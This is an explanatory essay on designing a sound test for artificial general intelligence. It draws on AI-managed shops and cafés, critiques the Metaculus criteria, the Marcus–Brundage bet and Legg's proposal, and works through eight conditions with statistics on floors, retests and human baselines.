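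In 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, with an AI agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff, but had trouble with work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

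Huxiu reports that by September the shop had lost $62,000 in its first four months, and that Luna had fallen behind with the rent and granted leave without judging whether it should. The figure is unconfirmed, because Huxiu's summary gives no source for it and no published account from Andon Labs seems to support it. Slashdot's headline on an SFGate report also says the shop was losing money fast, but doesn't confirm the amount. At the rate Huxiu reports, the original $100,000 would last about six and a half months.

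A loss is weak evidence about the manager's intelligence, because many new shops lose money under human managers too. To find out how much of the loss was Luna's fault, Andon Labs would have to give a person the same budget and a similar shop. It is also hard to judge an AI called Mona by the finances of the Stockholm café it runs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days and AI costs that often match or exceed the day's revenue. A human manager's wages would also exceed the revenue from so few purchases.

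Luna's individual mistakes are more informative than the balance sheet. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. A human manager might also let lateness go on too long, but would probably remember making a rule about it. A test that ends after a few hours could easily miss this weakness, since the rule would still be in the model's context.

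The shop also shows why a machine can succeed at many short tasks and still fail at a long one. Writing a job advertisement, interviewing an applicant and ordering stock are each brief, but a manager also has to notice in June that May's order was too large, and order less.

### What counts as help

People rarely work for months without help. A new employee asks where the files are, and a builder asks which tiles the client wants. If asking any question counted as a failure, few people would pass a test of unaided work.

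Huxiu describes a comparison published by OpenAI in which two models had to build a job-search website for somebody changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Measured by time worked without help, the older model was more independent, but Astra had identified a missing fact that only the user could supply. OpenAI chose the example itself, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks the right question.

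OpenAI's count of interventions would be more useful if it separated supplying a missing fact from correcting a mistake. A person who tells Astra the industry is giving it information any web designer would need, but a person who tells Luna about its own rule is doing part of the manager's job. An agent that asks one good question in eight hours is much closer to a capable colleague than one that has to be corrected once.

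How long the machine must work also depends on the definition of AGI. Chen and his co-authors set no minimum, whereas METR's own definition includes complicated projects that last months. Ordinary adults, not just experts, meet the longer standard when they plan weddings, renovate kitchens and bring up children, keeping track of their decisions along the way. A machine that can work on software for a day but loses track of its decisions while running a shop over a summer falls short of them in that respect, even if it writes much better programs.

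## What a sound test would have to contain

A machine can learn new games quickly and still do poor office work, or do both well but lose track of a project after a week. A sound test therefore has to set several conditions and require the same machine to meet all of them, just as a learner driver may have to pass an eyesight check, a theory paper and a road test. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. That is plausible if he means a single kind of task, but a single test can have several parts.

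A sound test should also report results for each part separately. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which compares existing ways of evaluating AI agents, argues that large benchmark collections add up scores from many tasks without separating the abilities behind them. Three existing proposals combine several conditions, but each leaves out something important.

### The Metaculus criteria

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters on Metaculus when somebody would publicly announce such a system. To qualify, a system must be able to:

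- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, pictures and sound, in which the judges ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, if it has suitable robot hands
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer to each.

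A single system has to do all four tasks. It must be integrated enough, for example, to name the parts of the car while assembling it. This requirement rules out four specialised programs behind one interface.

The exam used to require at least 75% in every subject as well as a mean of 90%. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, still has that wording. The February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the 90% mean. A system that scored 100% in 52 subjects and zero in the other five would average 91%, so it would pass the newer version and fail the older one.

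A minimum score in each subject is useful only if the questions are sound. "Are We Done with MMLU?" found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed. A system that knew virology perfectly could fall below the minimum because the answer key was wrong. Correcting the questions and answers would fix this while still requiring a system to pass every subject.

The Metaculus criteria mostly omit reliability. A system needs to pass the conversation and car tasks only once, so one that failed on nine cars and finished the tenth could qualify. The criteria also include almost no long-horizon work, since only the car might take a person more than a few hours. They specify no comparison group, requiring only that "at least some humans" can do each part. The question can also resolve without an independent test, on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets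 the criteria.

In October 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median forecast of November 2030, compared with April 2033 in February. The exam is probably no longer the obstacle. *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (isinlor, 2020) covered MMLU, and Metaculus recorded AI as having become competent at it on 20 June 2025.

*Forecasting AGI*, a blog post from early 2025, predicted that robotics would be the last of the four criteria that AI would meet. It also noted that developers hadn't tested most of the best models on MMLU or APPS, so a test tied to particular benchmarks may become hard to apply once companies stop using them. The post warned that the verdict could be wrong in either direction, since a system might meet all four criteria and still be unable to replace remote workers, or do every intellectual task and fail because it was clumsy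 with a model car.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks and divided the rest into three levels:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
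| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The eight-out-of-ten rule has odd results. A machine that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would fail, because it would still need two from the bottom row. Nearly everyone alive would fail too. But a machine that couldn't follow a film or a novel would pass if it did the other eight tasks, even though a teenager would understand the film better. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. The tasks are mixed because the two men drew on Marcus's earlier criteria both for AGI and for matching leading humans.

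Reliability is again the main omission. The descriptions of the novel and coding tasks include the word "reliably", but the rules don't say how many attempts a system must get right. One reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that a single legal brief without invented cases could be a fluke. The mathematical task is much better because, after advice from mathematicians, it requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. A similar rule would improve the other nine tasks.

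The bet allows some tailoring to each task, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage defend this on the grounds that nobody writes a great screenplay without having seen a film. That is reasonable, but a person learns from films herself, whereas engineers given ten person-weeks could build much of the solution into the software around the model.

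*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a comment he wrote in September 2026, after Astra's release, saying that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. But nobody seems to have tested Astra on all ten, so his comment doesn't show that it would fail them all.

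Two of the tasks look within reach. Astra has done very well at the games that ARC Prize designed, and it has formalised a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The judges would still have to decide whether simple grid games can represent "almost any new video game", and one proof falls short of the required 20 out of 20.

### Legg's search for failures

Shane Legg's proposal has two stages. According to The Decoder, a system must first pass a broad suite of cognitive tasks that people typically perform. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system. If they find none, Legg would call the system a minimal AGI.

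The search is valuable because a fixed list contains only the tasks its designers thought of. A team that noticed a machine misreading one clock could then test it on sundials, railway timetables and time zones. With full access, the team could also look through the training data for subjects that rarely appear in it, and test the machine on those.

Legg's test covers breadth better than the other two, but the reported version includes no required success rate, no task length, and no rule for deciding which weak points matter.

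No company seems to have published the results of such a search. It would probably find failures in current systems quickly, because Epoch AI's office tasks and Luna's few months running a shop were much less demanding tests and still exposed serious failures.

### Eight conditions

A better test would keep the best parts of all three proposals and fill the gaps:

1. The examiner names the comparison group before testing, because a score that is good for an adult may be poor for an accountant.
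2. The system has to reach a floor on every ability, so that brilliant mathematics can't hide a missing memory.
3. It attempts each kind of task many times, because one success may be luck, and a claim of 99% reliability needs about 300 trials.
4. Some tasks are of a kind that neither the system nor its developers have met, since practised skills don't show whether it can learn.
5. Some of the work lasts several days, because a system can't forget last week's decision in a one-hour test.
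6. The same model, harness and tools go through the whole test, because a change of harness alone can transform a score, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
7. The tasks stay private, so that nobody can train a system on the answers.
8. An independent examiner runs the test and checks the results, because the developer gains from a pass.

Burnell and colleagues say that tests of separate mental abilities are no substitute for testing a system on complete pieces of work, which is another reason for the multi-day condition. Their list of abilities includes prospective memory, or remembering to do something when the moment comes. An examiner could test this by telling the system on Monday to cancel an order if the supplier raises the price, then having the supplier raise it on Thursday.

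The examiner could use a program to generate unfamiliar tasks. AGI Society describes an older proposal of this type, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well a system adapts to generated interactive environments. Generating tasks takes little effort, but a program can't easily invent a difficult customer, so people would have to write some of the tasks.

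### One system, two verdicts

Suppose an examiner tests an invented system called Tern. To keep the example short, the test covers only six abilities, and Tern passes if it at least matches the median member of the comparison group on every one. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly, from enough trials that chance hardly matters:

| Ability | Tern | Median educated adult | Median specialist |
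|---|---|---|---|
| Learn an unfamiliar card game | 84 | 70 | 88 (tournament players) |
| Remember a week's instructions | 78 | 72 | 90 (personal assistants) |
| Find the flaw in an argument | 91 | 65 | 86 (judges) |
| Understand a diagram | 80 | 76 | 93 (engineers) |
| Calm an angry customer | 74 | 68 | 85 (mediators) |
| Organise a five-day event | 71 | 66 | 82 (event managers) |
| **Floors reached** | | **6 of 6** | **1 of 6** |
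| **Verdict** | | **Pass** | **Fail** |

Tern's answers, the tasks and the rule are the same in both columns, and only the comparison group differs. One newspaper could report that a machine had passed a test of general intelligence, and another that it had failed in five of six areas. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would be much use without a description of the comparison group. The specialists would fail the second version of the test too, since few judges are also good at running events.

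Most educated adults would fail a test that required at least a median score on every ability, so an examiner who wants people in the comparison group to usually pass needs to set a lower minimum score. If the minimum for each ability is the 5th percentile, each one excludes 5% of the group. Ten such minimums exclude at most 50%, so at least half the group passes, however the abilities are related.

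A floor that low would also admit a machine at the 6th percentile in everything. To exclude such a weak machine, the examiner could keep the floor, which would rule out large gaps in ability, and also require an average at least as high as the median person's. The old Metaculus wording similarly combined a floor with a mean.

### The price of strictness

Requiring every floor makes the test vulnerable to measurement errors. Suppose a system truly meets all ten floors, and the test detects this correctly 95% of the time for each ability. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes all ten is

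0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

so the test wrongly fails a qualified system 40% of the time. Strictness does protect against the opposite mistake. If the test overlooks a real shortfall 5% of the time, a system that is short on exactly one ability has only about a 3% chance of passing.

The examiner could allow one retest, with new tasks, on any ability the system fails. Or the examiner could run more trials from the start. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, about 2.4 times as many trials would raise a qualified system's overall chance of passing to 95%:

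| Procedure | System that meets all ten floors passes | System short on one floor passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test of each ability | 60% | 3% |
| One retest of any failed ability | 98% | 10% |
| 2.4 times as many trials, no retest | 95% | 0.5% |

Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: randomness in the system's answers, badly made tasks, and tests that measure the wrong ability. More trials are better when practical, but they reduce only the first. If a memory test really measures eyesight, 1,000 more trials will only give a more precise measurement of eyesight.

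Errors may also be correlated. A fault in the test harness could spoil the results for several abilities at once, so a qualified system's failures would tend to fall in the same run. Its chance of passing would then be higher than 60%, and at most 95%.

Repeated entries also make a lucky pass more likely. With one test of each ability, a developer who entered the same slightly deficient system 20 times would have about a 47% chance of passing at least once. The examiner should therefore limit entries and publish every result.

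### Training for the test

Developers will train their systems to pass any test that brings prestige. Another reader of the bet cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. This reader wanted to examine how a system reasons internally instead, since companies compete to beat tests of AI in a way they don't with tests of people. Inspecting the system could help a team find weak points. But a system could have a convincing internal model of a kitchen and still cook badly, so the examiner would still have to test what it does.

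Keeping tasks private doesn't stop developers from training on thousands of similar ones. The examiner can make this less effective by choosing some kinds of task after the developer has handed over the finished system, and by retiring tasks after use. Legg's search also helps, because the teams decide what to try while studying the system. Once the possible tasks are too varied for developers to predict, training for the test looks much like building a general system.

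### Paying for the human baselines

A baseline is expensive but affordable for a large company. Suppose 100 educated adults each spend two hours on each of ten abilities and 40 hours on a longer piece of work. That is 6,000 hours, or $180,000 at $30 an hour. Specialists at $150 an hour would cost $900,000. Writing and checking the tasks would cost extra. For comparison, $1 million of computing counts as a modest cost for a single task in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

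Replacing the tasks could mean paying for a new baseline each time. Burnell and colleagues suggest scoring with item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty separately from the ability of whoever attempts it. If a smaller group did a mixture of old and new tasks, the examiner could use their results to put both sets of tasks on the same scale, and would then need to retest the full sample only occasionally.

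### Which failures count

People who spend months looking for mistakes will find some in any machine or person, so Legg's second stage needs a rule for which failures count. A sensible rule is to count a failure only if most of the comparison group would avoid it under the same conditions. The examiner could check this by giving the same task to 50 members of the group who hadn't seen it before. The system should also have to fail on several new versions of the task, so that one unlucky answer doesn't decide the result.

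Under this rule, a mistake in multiplying two eight-digit numbers without a calculator wouldn't count against a machine in a comparison with ordinary adults, because most of them would get it wrong too. Forgetting a rule it wrote itself a few weeks earlier probably would count. The choice of group matters here as much as it does for the floors. For example, overlooking an obscure tax exemption would count against a machine compared with accountants, but not against one compared with adults in general.

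The rule is still too harsh if one such failure fails the system. Plenty of capable people can't do things most others can, such as recognise faces or find their way around a familiar building. The teams could therefore question several volunteers from the comparison group for a week each, and the machine for a week without access to its inner workings. If they found two or three such failures in a typical volunteer and 30 in the machine, the machine would have much larger gaps than a person. If they found two or three in each, the machine's failures would be no reason to call it less general than the people it was compared with.
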